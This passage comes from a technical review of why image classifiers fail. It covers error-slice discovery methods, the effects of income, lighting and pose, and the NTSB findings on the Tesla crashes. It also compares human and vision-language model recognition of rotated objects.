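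### Household photographs from rich and poor homes

Factor labels like those in ImageNet-X can also help explain why a classifier does worse for some groups of people. Dollar Street contains 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries, along with each household's income. In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues labelled about 14,000 of these photographs with the sixteen factors. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses. CLIP's accuracy dropped by as much as 25.7% between income groups, and most of the other models they tested had similar gaps. Image resolution and the number of training images per class explained little of these gaps.

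The factors most associated with CLIP's errors in low-income homes were texture, occlusion and darker lighting. In high-income homes, the main factor was small objects. Annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Gustafson and colleagues subtract 1 from the ImageNet-X error ratio, so that 0 means no association. On this scale, texture scored 0.88 for CLIP overall and 1.7 in low-income homes. The paper does not make clear whether the 1.7 compares errors with all low-income photographs or with photographs from every income group. If the comparison includes every income group, part of the 1.7 reflects only that unusual textures are more common in poorer homes.

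To test whether texture was a cause, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained by Geirhos and colleagues' method to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs with an unusual texture, top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, a gain of 4.1 points. On photographs with an unusual texture from Africa the gain was 3.0 points, and on those from Asia it was 0.6.

This supports the idea that texture contributes to the errors, but the effect on the income gap is small. Only about a tenth of low-income photographs have the texture label, so a gain of 4.1 points on those adds about 0.4 points to accuracy on all low-income photographs. The gain is also uncertain because, by the paper's counts, at most about 390 low-income photographs have the label, so 4.1 points amounts to about 16 photographs at most.

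### Finding groups without a list of factors

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, describe a network that often failed to find broccoli when it was on a pizza. People are unlikely to list a factor like that in advance. An error slice is a group of images that share a describable property and on which a model does unusually badly. Error-slice discovery is a way of finding these groups automatically.

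An influential early method is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). First, CLIP computes features for each image. The program then sorts the images into slices by both content and error. It scores how well an image fits a slice as

fit = P(slice) × P(features | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(answer | slice)]^γ

where "answer" is the model's prediction, and γ sets how much the errors count relative to the content. The program alternates between assigning images to slices and recalculating what each slice looks like.

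Suppose two slices are equally large and contain only photographs of stop signs. A detector misses 10% of the signs in slice A and 80% in slice B. It also misses the sign in a new photograph, whose features fit A slightly better, with a density of 0.3 against 0.2 for B. If γ is 0, only the content counts, and the photograph belongs to A with a probability of 60%. If γ is 1, each density is multiplied by the slice's miss rate, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for B, so the photograph belongs to B with a probability of 84%. A very large γ would group images almost entirely by error, and the images in a slice might have no common subject.

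Domino describes a slice by averaging the features of the slice's images and subtracting the average for the whole class, which removes what all stop signs have in common. CLIP also computes features for text, so Domino can then search thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

The last step is to test the slices on images that played no part in finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings, each with at least one known slice on which a model did badly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the settings with photographs, its first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice. Since Domino missed most of the known slices, its finding no problem slices is weak evidence that a model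 has no serious flaws, and its developers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

### Descriptions that fail on new images

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such slices. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images chosen by Domino, by another method called PlaneSpot, or at random from a network's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then found other images that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the class.

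The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Of the 180 descriptions, 44 were too specific or unusual to test, because fewer than 15 matching images turned up for each.

Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to a correct conclusion. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods overall. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can happen. A model might recognise 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors can collect the other 10% into a coherent group of zebras with people, all misclassified.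 A person who sees only this group would conclude that people in the picture cause the errors.

Many groups also had no obvious description. Three students described what the images in each group had in common. They agreed on only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30% of them.

### Newer methods

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is one of two newer methods that try to produce better descriptions of groups of errors. It uses a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. The program finds the concepts that most affect the network's wrong answers, groups the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts its images have in common.

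The table compares it with Domino on networks of this kind. The score is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice, averaged over the slices.

| Dataset | Known error slices | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
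| MNIST-Sum | Two pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Part of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from grouping only the misclassified images, while Domino also has to sort the correctly classified ones. CB-SLICE needs concept labels for the training images, and it cannot find causes that those concepts don't cover.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions instead of groups. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and derives more from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The program keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. Because the program works on individual objects, it can find errors that depend on how one object relates to another, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person.

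To test GH-ESD, the researchers had experts define 42 error slices in about 12,000 images, half for detecting objects and half for outlining them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD scored 0.73 by the same ten-image measure, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. Of GH-ESD's 102 slices, 74% matched a known one, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. But the researchers had replaced the models' predictions with correct answers for objects outside the known slices, which removed the scattered errors that would make the task harder in practice.

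Scores from the two papers are not comparable, because Konforti and colleagues used a different task on CelebA and drew their Waterbirds validation images from the training set, where the unusual combinations are rarer. Zhang and colleagues report scores for Domino of 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, far above its scores in the table.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Some groups can look bad by chance, as with the ranked rooms in ObjectNet, and error-slice programs try far more groups. If none of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations had a real effect, about 183 would still pass a test at the usual 5% threshold. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warned about this problem, particularly for small samples. To guard against this, *SubROC* (2025) searches for groups in one part of the data and tests them on the rest. It compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the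 same size and mix of classes, then makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of groups it tests.

GH-ESD's main test can easily pick up chance findings, because it calculates the trend in many small sets of objects, some with as few as five, and keeps the steepest. A version with a significance test and a correction for multiple testing did about as well, so chance findings may not have been a serious problem on this benchmark.

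Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured the loss that such protection causes. They studied a language model's errors, but the same statistics apply to images. Their program compares error rates with and without each property, then randomly shuffles the properties among the examples to measure how large a difference chance produces. A pattern that stands out must also reappear in separate examples with a difference of at least 10 percentage points.

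In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, the program found a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for the program to find it in 80% of simulations. When there were no real patterns, the program reported at least one false pattern in up to 8.5% of simulations, compared with at most 1.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a search within a single class would miss most moderate weaknesses if it properly limited false patterns.

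### Naming a correlate instead of a cause

Even a slice that holds up on new images can have a misleading description. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays after reversing 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. They used a method based on Domino to find the errors and the words most typical of them. The word "portable" stood out. In this collection it indicates a frontal view, so it pointed to the right images, but replacing a hospital's portable machines would not correct the labels.

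In the Waterbirds dataset, a water background alone does not explain every misclassified land bird, although the known error slices suggest that it causes such errors. The network that Konforti and colleagues studied correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. In one group that it got wrong, it had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. One can test directly whether the size error contributed by correcting the size prediction and seeing whether the classification changes, which is not possible in an ordinary classifier because it has no separate size prediction.

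Another test is to train on images that fit the description and see whether the errors go away. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Average precision on bicycles, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary training on all the bicycle images. They reported the result for all bicycles, not for the partly hidden ones. They also did not try giving the same extra weight to a random selection of bicycle images, so some of the gain could come from the change in training method.

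## Lighting, and why rendered and annotated test sets disagree

Sorting a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet reveals little about bad lighting because ImageNet has few badly lit photographs, so researchers who wanted to study lighting had to make their own pictures. Their results range from a drop of two or three percentage points to almost complete failure, partly because they changed different things about the light. Tests of pose also disagree. Pose is one of the models' strengths in ImageNet-X but their largest weakness in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues.

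### What light does to the numbers

In simplified form, a camera records this value for each pixel and colour:

value = clip(k × L × r + glare + noise)

Here r is the share of light the surface reflects, and L is the amount of light falling on it. The exposure, k, depends on how long the shutter stays open, how wide the lens opening is and how much the camera amplifies the signal. "Clip" rounds the result to a whole number and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255.

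Suppose the side of a white truck has a pixel value of 200 and the sky behind it 240. Halving the exposure gives 100 and 120, and doubling those numbers restores the picture. Raising the exposure by half would give 300 and 360, so both become 255, the maximum value. Cutting the exposure to a hundredth gives 2 and 2.4, which both round to 2. In these last two cases the truck's edge disappears, and no later correction can recover it.

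| Effect | Can rescaling the values undo it? | Can altered training pictures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture darker or brighter | Yes, until different values merge | Yes, a program can imitate it easily |
| Colour cast | Yes, colour by colour, unless the light lacks a colour entirely | Yes, by tinting |
| Shadows | No, because L varies across the picture | Partly, since realistic shadows depend on three-dimensional shape |
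| Glare | Partly, by subtraction if it is even | Partly |
| Sensor noise | No, because brightening amplifies it too | Yes, by adding noise |
| Clipping | No | Only by teaching the network to use what is left |

Shadows are difficult because a pale surface in the shade can have the same pixel value as a dark surface in the sun. Dim light also makes images noisier relative to their brightness, because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%.

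Most classifiers do not correct for lighting before they process a picture. The usual preparation subtracts the same average pixel values from every picture, so a dark picture stays dark.

### A white truck under a bright sky

Papers on robustness often mention a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck crossing the road. Alcorn and colleagues described the crash as a failure to recognise a white truck against a brightly lit sky, and suggested the view may have been unlike the system's training data.

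The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of the crash did not confirm that explanation. According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem. Glare therefore probably did not affect the car's camera, but the sunlit trailer could still have been hard to distinguish from the sky. The investigators could not check this, because the only images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

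Investigators found that the car failed to brake because its collision-warning and emergency-braking system was designed to detect vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, not ones crossing its path. The system could brake for an object it had not identified as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. In track tests by the US road-safety regulator, neither the Tesla nor another manufacturer's car responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car's driver, who relied too much on the automation.

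The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another Tesla hitting a crossing semitrailer in Florida, in March 2019. It happened at 6:17 in the morning, before sunrise, so this kind of collision can occur without a bright sky. The 2016 crash is therefore poor evidence that lighting causes recognition errors.

### PUG: ImageNet

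PUG: ImageNet, one of the image sets introduced in *PUG*, provides a more controlled test. It has 88,328 pictures made with a video-game engine, showing 724 three-dimensional objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each object appears in 122 pictures, and only one factor changes at a time. *PUG* tests existing classifiers on these pictures without retraining them. The table averages the published scores of the eleven networks in the paper's main comparison. These networks scored between 62.9% and 85.8% on ImageNet's validation photographs.

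| Factor changed | Pictures per object | Scene | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's yaw | 6 | Salt flats | 44.4% |
| Size | 6 | Salt flats | 41.0% |
| Texture | 9 | Salt flats | 32.9% |
| Background | 64 | 64 different scenes | 29.3% |
| Object's pitch | 6 | Salt flats | 25.9% |
| Object's roll | 6 | Salt flats | 24.3% |
| Light | 7 | Opera house | 8.5% |

The remaining 18 pictures of each object change the camera's orientation. Accuracy was lowest by far when the light changed, ranging from 3.3% for one version of CLIP to 19.1% for Swin, a vision transformer. However, the way the researchers chose the lights makes it unsafe to conclude that lighting is the most harmful factor.

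The paper describes seven levels of light intensity, but the settings it lists are seven colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Each colour is as pure as the format allows. Pure blue light contains no red or green, so a ripe tomato under it would look almost black unless the scene had other lamps. Removing one or two of the three primary colours also reduces the total light. The test therefore changes colour and brightness together, and by far more than most everyday lighting does.

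The scene changed as well as the light, because the lighting tests used only the opera house, while the pose, size and texture tests used a plain salt flat. The difference between 8.5% and 44.4% therefore includes the effect of moving the object indoors.

The published scores show that this effect can be large. The CLIP model with 3.3% accuracy was tested on seven opera-house pictures of each object, one of them in white light. Even if all of its correct answers were on the white-light pictures, it recognised at most 7 × 3.3%, or about 23%, of the objects in white light. On the salt flats, it recognised 43.8% of the pictures in which only yaw changed. Coloured light therefore cannot explain at least 20 points of the difference. Comparing each colour with white light in the same scene would remove this problem, and the set already contains the pictures needed.

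On the salt flats, average accuracy on pictures of objects turned left or right was 34 points below the networks' average on ImageNet, even though such turns usually produce ordinary views. Some of this drop probably comes from the 3D models, the strange setting or the difference between renders and photographs. The main comparison has no separate score for upright objects under standard conditions, so one cannot calculate an accuracy gap for each factor as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

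### Can people recognise the pictures?

The paper does not report a test with human viewers. The researchers chose the 3D models by hand, but their documentation says that the models vary significantly in quality and that they did not remove pictures in which something blocks the object.

They checked whether a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, could recognise each class at least once. It failed completely on only three classes: submarine, shirt and loupe. They inferred that the changed factors probably caused its failures on the other classes. This check is weak because a class passes with one correct answer. Locomotives passed with an accuracy of 0.31%, or one picture in 320. Each class also contains about five different objects on average, so recognising one locomotive is little evidence that the model can recognise the others.

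The check probably did not include lighting. The accuracies listed for the classes all fit totals of 64 pictures per object, the number of backgrounds, but not 122, the number of pictures of each object in the full set. It is therefore unknown how many of the objects a person could name under pure blue light.

The researchers also found no statistically significant relationship between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on any of the factors. For light, the correlation was 0.53. Judging by the published significance values, they compared about nine networks, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The result is therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship or none.

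### Pictures from an image generator

ImageNet-D, a test set from 2024, uses pictures made by a text-to-image model instead of a game engine. They show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, so the set does not test lighting directly. ImageNet-D keeps only pictures that several existing classifiers got wrong. People also checked the pictures, which is an advantage over PUG: ImageNet. But because the pictures were selected for causing failures, a low score on ImageNet-D does not show how often a classifier fails on such pictures in general. The same limit applies to successful searches for bad poses.

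Image generators also give researchers less control than game engines do. *PUG* notes that a generator may not follow all of a prompt. Asking for the same mug in dimmer light can produce a slightly different mug, whereas a game engine can change only the light.

### Real photographs from nearly black to nearly white

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real everyday objects, such as cups, ties and keyboards, under controlled light. They put the objects on a grey cloth in a blacked-out room with two lamps, which gave either 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, similar to twilight. A camera on a tripod went through the combinations of 18 shutter speeds, five lens openings and seven sensitivity settings. The set has 37,558 photographs of 100 scenes, each with two to five objects of the same class in ordinary poses.

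A long exposure can compensate for dim light. If 1/125 of a second is right at 1,000 lux, the camera needs 0.8 seconds at 10 lux with the other settings unchanged. The researchers therefore sorted the photographs by how many stops they were from the camera's automatic exposure. Each stop doubles or halves the light the camera records, so a photograph five stops too dark received 1/32 of the right amount.

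All 23 classifiers were most accurate within about two stops of the right exposure. Underexposure reduced their accuracy more than overexposure did. Larger networks with more training data were less affected. For example, a convolutional CLIP model trained on two billion captioned images was still right more than 70% of the time on photographs that were almost entirely black or white.

In a related experiment, people saw some of the photographs for a fifth of a second each and then answered questions about them. When the photographs were more than three stops too dark, people did no better than guessing. This suggests that some information survives in pictures that look black. A person may be unable to distinguish pixel values of 2 and 5 on a screen, but a network receives the exact numbers. The researchers had also discarded any photograph in which more than 95% of the pixels were completely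 black or white, so the rest kept at least some detail.

Some of the classifiers' errors had causes other than bad exposure. Most networks did 10% to 50% worse on the whole set than on ImageNet, partly because they had trouble recognizing modern phones, and most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009. The comparison between exposures avoids this problem because it uses the same objects at each exposure.

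Noise and other small differences also mattered. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs that showed the same scene at the same exposure but used different camera settings. These photographs look nearly identical, yet even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of the groups. The true figure may be higher, because they counted a group as inconsistent only if the standard deviation of a classifier's results exceeded their average. When answers are either right or wrong, that happens only if the classifier is wrong on about half of the group or more, so a group with just a few errors would not count.

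The study also helps explain why ImageNet-X has so few photographs with unusual lighting. It examined the camera settings stored with photographs in 13 well-known image collections. Only 3.3% of the photographs had complete information, but 50% to 80% came from cameras on automatic settings, which usually produce a good exposure. Bad exposure is therefore rare in these training collections as well as in the test sets.

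The test is easier than photographing outdoors at night, because the camera was on a tripod and nothing in the scenes moved, so exposures of up to 30 seconds caused no motion blur. Other test sets use photographs taken in the dark. *IA-CLAHE* (2026) tests a method of contrast correction on CODaN, which has 3,000 daytime and 3,000 night-time test photographs of ten kinds of object. The classifier trains only on daytime photographs. This design can measure the total loss of accuracy at night, but it cannot separate the effect of darkness from those of headlights, blur or different surroundings.

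ExDark has 7,363 low-light photographs for testing detectors. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) uses a generative model to brighten each photograph before a detector searches it for objects. The method reached a mean average precision of 87.1% and outperformed earlier methods on all twelve kinds of object. Brightening can evidently help a detector use detail that remains in a dark photograph. But ExDark has no daylight photographs of the same scenes, so the score does not measure how much of the accuracy lost to darkness the method recovers.

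### Why the lighting results differ

The four controlled tests changed the light in different ways and started from very different levels of accuracy.

| Study | What changed | Accuracy before the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | Brightness of white light, three levels | About 3%, in random poses | Median difference of 2.29 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Colour of the light | 72% or 83%, depending on training | Average drop of 2.1 or 3.2 points |
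| *PUG* | White light and six pure colours | Not reported | Accuracy of 3% to 19% |
| Kotseruba and Tsotsos | Exposure of real photographs | Close to ImageNet scores for most of the best networks | Lower accuracy for every network |

The 2.29-point difference may reflect a large effect of brightness, because the objects were in random poses and the network recognised only about 3% of the pictures. Alcorn and colleagues rendered the objects in bright, medium and dark settings, took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings for each object, and reported the median. Suppose the network's accuracy on an object was 4.2% in bright light, 3.1% in medium light and 1.9% in the dark. The difference is only 2.3 points, but the network has lost more than half of its correct answers. The same proportional loss from 83%, its accuracy on upright objects, would be about 45 points.

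This experiment doesn't show whether such a loss would occur, because the researchers tested upright objects only in medium light. They used the comparison to support a narrower claim, that networks fail on unusual poses however bright the light is. The wrong answers also support this claim. The 50 most common labels in each of the three light settings overlapped. For the median object, 47.1% of the labels on any of the three lists were on all three, which means that roughly 29 to 36 of the 50 labels on each list were shared by all of them. The light always came from straight above, so the experiment did not test the effect of its direction.

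Ibrahim and colleagues began with high accuracy, so they could have detected a large effect. The small gap they found is good evidence that a change in colour did little harm in their renders. This evidence does not cover darkness, shadows or glare, which they did not vary.

Their result appears to conflict with the one in *PUG*, since both tests changed the colour of the light, but the tests differed in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues had trained each network, or at least its final layer, on renders of the same 54 classes, while the networks in PUG: ImageNet had no such training. Ibrahim and colleagues also placed their objects in front of ordinary photographs, which a coloured lamp in the renderer would not have tinted, whereas the light in PUG: ImageNet could change the whole scene. These differences, together with the effect of the opera house, could account for much of the disagreement,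 although no experiment has tested them one at a time.

ImageNet-X cannot settle the question, because its lighting labels cover mild differences in too few photographs to give precise error ratios.

### Why pose looks like a strength in ImageNet-X

The test sets disagree about pose mostly because they define it differently. ImageNet-X counts any difference in pose from the prototypes, and most of these differences are mild. None of the annotators' twenty most common one-word summaries describes an object upside down or lying on its side.

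Rendered tests contain far more of these unusual poses, because they cover the range of angles evenly and photographers do not. The networks tested in *PUG* recognised 44.4% of the pictures that changed yaw but only about 25% of those that changed pitch or roll. Most of the differences that ImageNet-X records as pose are probably closer to a change of yaw.

A low error ratio for pose can therefore hide a severe weakness. Suppose 5% of the photographs labelled for pose show a really odd pose, and a network is wrong on 70% of those but on only 17% of the rest. Its error rate on all pose photographs is

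0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 17% ≈ 19.7%

The network's error rate is 53 points higher on odd poses than on ordinary ones. But if it is wrong on 24% of all photographs, its error ratio for pose is 0.82, which makes pose look like a strength.

The error ratio also depends on how common a factor is, because photographs with the factor are part of the overall average. If a share s of the photographs have the factor, and the network is wrong R times as often on them as on the others, then

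error ratio = R / (s × R + 1 − s)

Suppose a network errs twice as often on photographs with a given factor as on the rest (R = 2). Texture is the top factor for 0.6% of photographs, so its error ratio, which is the error rate on those photographs divided by the overall rate, would be 1.99. Pose is the top factor for 30%, so its ratio would be 1.54. Counting every photograph ticked for pose, which is 80% of them, would lower the ratio to 1.11. Even if the network erred only on those photographs, the ratio could not exceed 1.25.

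This effect pulls the ratio for a common factor towards 1 but cannot push it below 1. A measured ratio of 0.8 for pose means that R is about 0.74, so the network really was wrong less often on the pose photographs than on the others. One likely reason is that their differences in pose are mild. Another is that each photograph has a single top factor, which is usually pose when the annotator described nothing more striking, such as an odd texture or an object hiding part of the main one. Photographs without such problems are probably easier to classify.

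Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured which differences are associated with errors in real photographs, whereas the rendered tests measure the effect of changing only the pose.

To connect the two results, researchers would need to know how far each object in ImageNet is turned from its canonical view, but the ImageNet-X labels record only that the pose is different. If researchers estimated the angle in each photograph, they could plot accuracy against it and see whether it drops as steeply for real photographs as for renders.

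## Vision-language models, human viewers and robots

A network may fail on a turned object because the object is hard for anyone to recognise at that angle. ObjectNet's results from human viewers could not rule this out, because the viewers had a different task from the networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same pictures and the same two labels to choose from. With time to look, people recognised almost every turned object, as did one family of vision-language models, Google's Gemini. The other models missed many.

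### People and models on the same pictures

The researchers took 3D models of 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet class, and rendered each one upright and in 180 random rotations, with no background. They ran the rotated pictures through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the network with the smallest gap in Abbas and Deny's comparison. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that the network named correctly and one that it got wrong. The network made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set has 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones.

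Each question offered the correct label and a wrong one, for example "bow tie" and "hammerhead shark", so guessing would give 50%. The wrong label was the one EfficientNet had mistakenly given or, for pictures it had classified correctly, usually its second choice. Twenty-four people took part. For five image-only networks, the answer was whichever of the two labels scored higher. Most of the vision-language models received the picture and both labels in a prompt, while SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, picked the label that matched the picture better.

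| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
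| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The bare renders did not cause the image-only networks' errors, since all five scored at least 91% on objects within 10 degrees of upright. On the rotated pictures, the best of them was SWAG, which had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. Its 70.1% is weaker than it sounds. If a viewer recognises a share r of the objects and guesses on the others, then

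accuracy = r + (1 − r) / 2

By this estimate, SWAG recognised about 40% of the rotated objects, while people with unlimited time recognised about 98%. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because an answer that matched neither label counted as wrong.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons for Gemini's success. A vision-language model receives both labels along with the picture, so it may be able to check each one against what is visible, as a person can. An image-only network cannot do this, because it scores the same 1,000 classes whatever the question. Gemini may also have trained on more images of rotated objects, or even on these objects, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to tell.

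Small differences between the vision-language models mean little, because the wording of the prompt affected the scores. On the pictures EfficientNet had misclassified, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

### What extra viewing time adds

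Before the test with unlimited time, half of the viewers had seen each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering checkerboard, called a mask, then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. Each viewer saw each object in only one pose, so nobody could recognise a turned object from having seen it upright.

When people saw an image for 40 milliseconds, they recognised most upright objects but did no better than the image-only networks on rotated ones. Rotated objects needed more time. At 150 milliseconds, accuracy was back to normal on upright objects but still about 10 points short on rotated ones. With no time limit, people took two seconds on average. In 1985, the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur similarly found that people took longer to name a sketch of an object the further it was turned from upright.

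The brain may use this time to accumulate evidence, since coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different moments and a longer look averages out noise. Signals may also loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Previous studies suggest that visual signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds and that this feedback starts afterwards, so a mask at 40 milliseconds would disrupt it more than one at 150. Brain regions outside the visual system can also direct attention and eye movements, but they probably act too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

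The image-only networks process each picture in a single pass and cannot spend longer on a difficult one. Ollikka and colleagues therefore suggest that adding loops to networks might help with unusual poses. Their experiment is consistent with this idea but does not test it, because a longer look gives viewers time both for more looping and for accumulating more evidence.

Viewing time may also explain why an earlier comparison was more favourable to networks. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks were closing the gap with people on distorted images. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and the distortions, such as blur and colour changes, mostly left the object's overall layout intact.

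### Do hurried people make the same mistakes as networks?

Two viewers can have the same score but fail on different pictures. To compare the mistakes themselves, the researchers used a measure called error consistency. It starts from how often two viewers would agree by chance, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

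error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 70% of the pictures. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Their error consistency is 0 if they agree on 58% of the pictures, and 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5 if they agree on 79%.

The image-only networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. Part of this difference may come from guessing. By the earlier estimate, a person who scores 70% recognises only about 40% of the objects and guesses on the rest. Random guesses lower the person's consistency with a network even if both find the same pictures hard.

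Average scores, which are less sensitive to individual guesses, support the same conclusion. The five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had named correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of pictures, even when they saw each one for only 40 milliseconds. A pose that causes one network to fail therefore often causes others to fail too, without being especially hard for people who see it only briefly.

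Ollikka and colleagues think people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. The networks correctly identified some views of a jellyfish that most people got wrong, possibly because its shape, seen briefly, could also be that of a lampshade. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them after seeing the answers. They say a proper test would have to vary the objects' texture separately from their structure.

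### Choosing pictures that fool one network

The choice of pictures puts networks at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, and the other networks tend to fail on the same ones. The researchers left EfficientNet out of the comparison and also reported results for the pictures it had named correctly. On those, people were nearly 100% accurate and SWAG scored 82%, so people still did better, but by a smaller margin. The researchers add that they did not have to search for rare poses, because EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of random poses in Abbas and Deny's study.

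That figure allows a rough correction, which is not in the paper. If 14.5% of the rotated pictures had been EfficientNet's failures, the image-only networks would have averaged

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

instead of 67.1%. People would still have been more than 20 points ahead.

The labels may also favour people. Every wrong label came from EfficientNet's guesses, so similar networks were likely to choose it, even on pictures EfficientNet had named correctly. A person who cannot identify a twisted bow tie can still see that it is not a hammerhead shark. People would probably score below 98.9% if they had to name each object without help, but networks would probably lose accuracy too, because they would have to choose from 1,000 labels instead of two. The experiment is good evidence that the objects remain recognisable when turned, but a less reliable measure of how much better people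 are than networks at recognising them.

### Naming an object and judging its orientation

A model can identify a chair without detecting that the chair is on its side. If its features were fully invariant to pose, it would recognise a chair in any pose but could not tell how the chair was turned. The ability to judge orientation therefore needs a separate test.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can tell how far a whole photograph has been rotated. The models choose between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise. The main test uses 300 photographs and a smaller one uses 50. Both exclude pictures that look much the same after a turn, such as a simple tabletop seen from above. On the smaller set, people were right more than 97% of the time at every angle. The table shows three models' accuracy on the larger set.

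| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini Flash | 100% | 30% | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 69% | 93% | 19% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised an upside-down photograph, but neither it nor Gemini Flash nor Qwen could tell a quarter-turn to the left from one to the right. A model that recognised every sideways photograph but guessed the direction would average 50% across the 90-degree and 270-degree rotations. GPT-4o averaged 44%, Gemini Flash 37% and Qwen 30%. On the smaller test, the stronger models GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also could not reliably distinguish the two directions.

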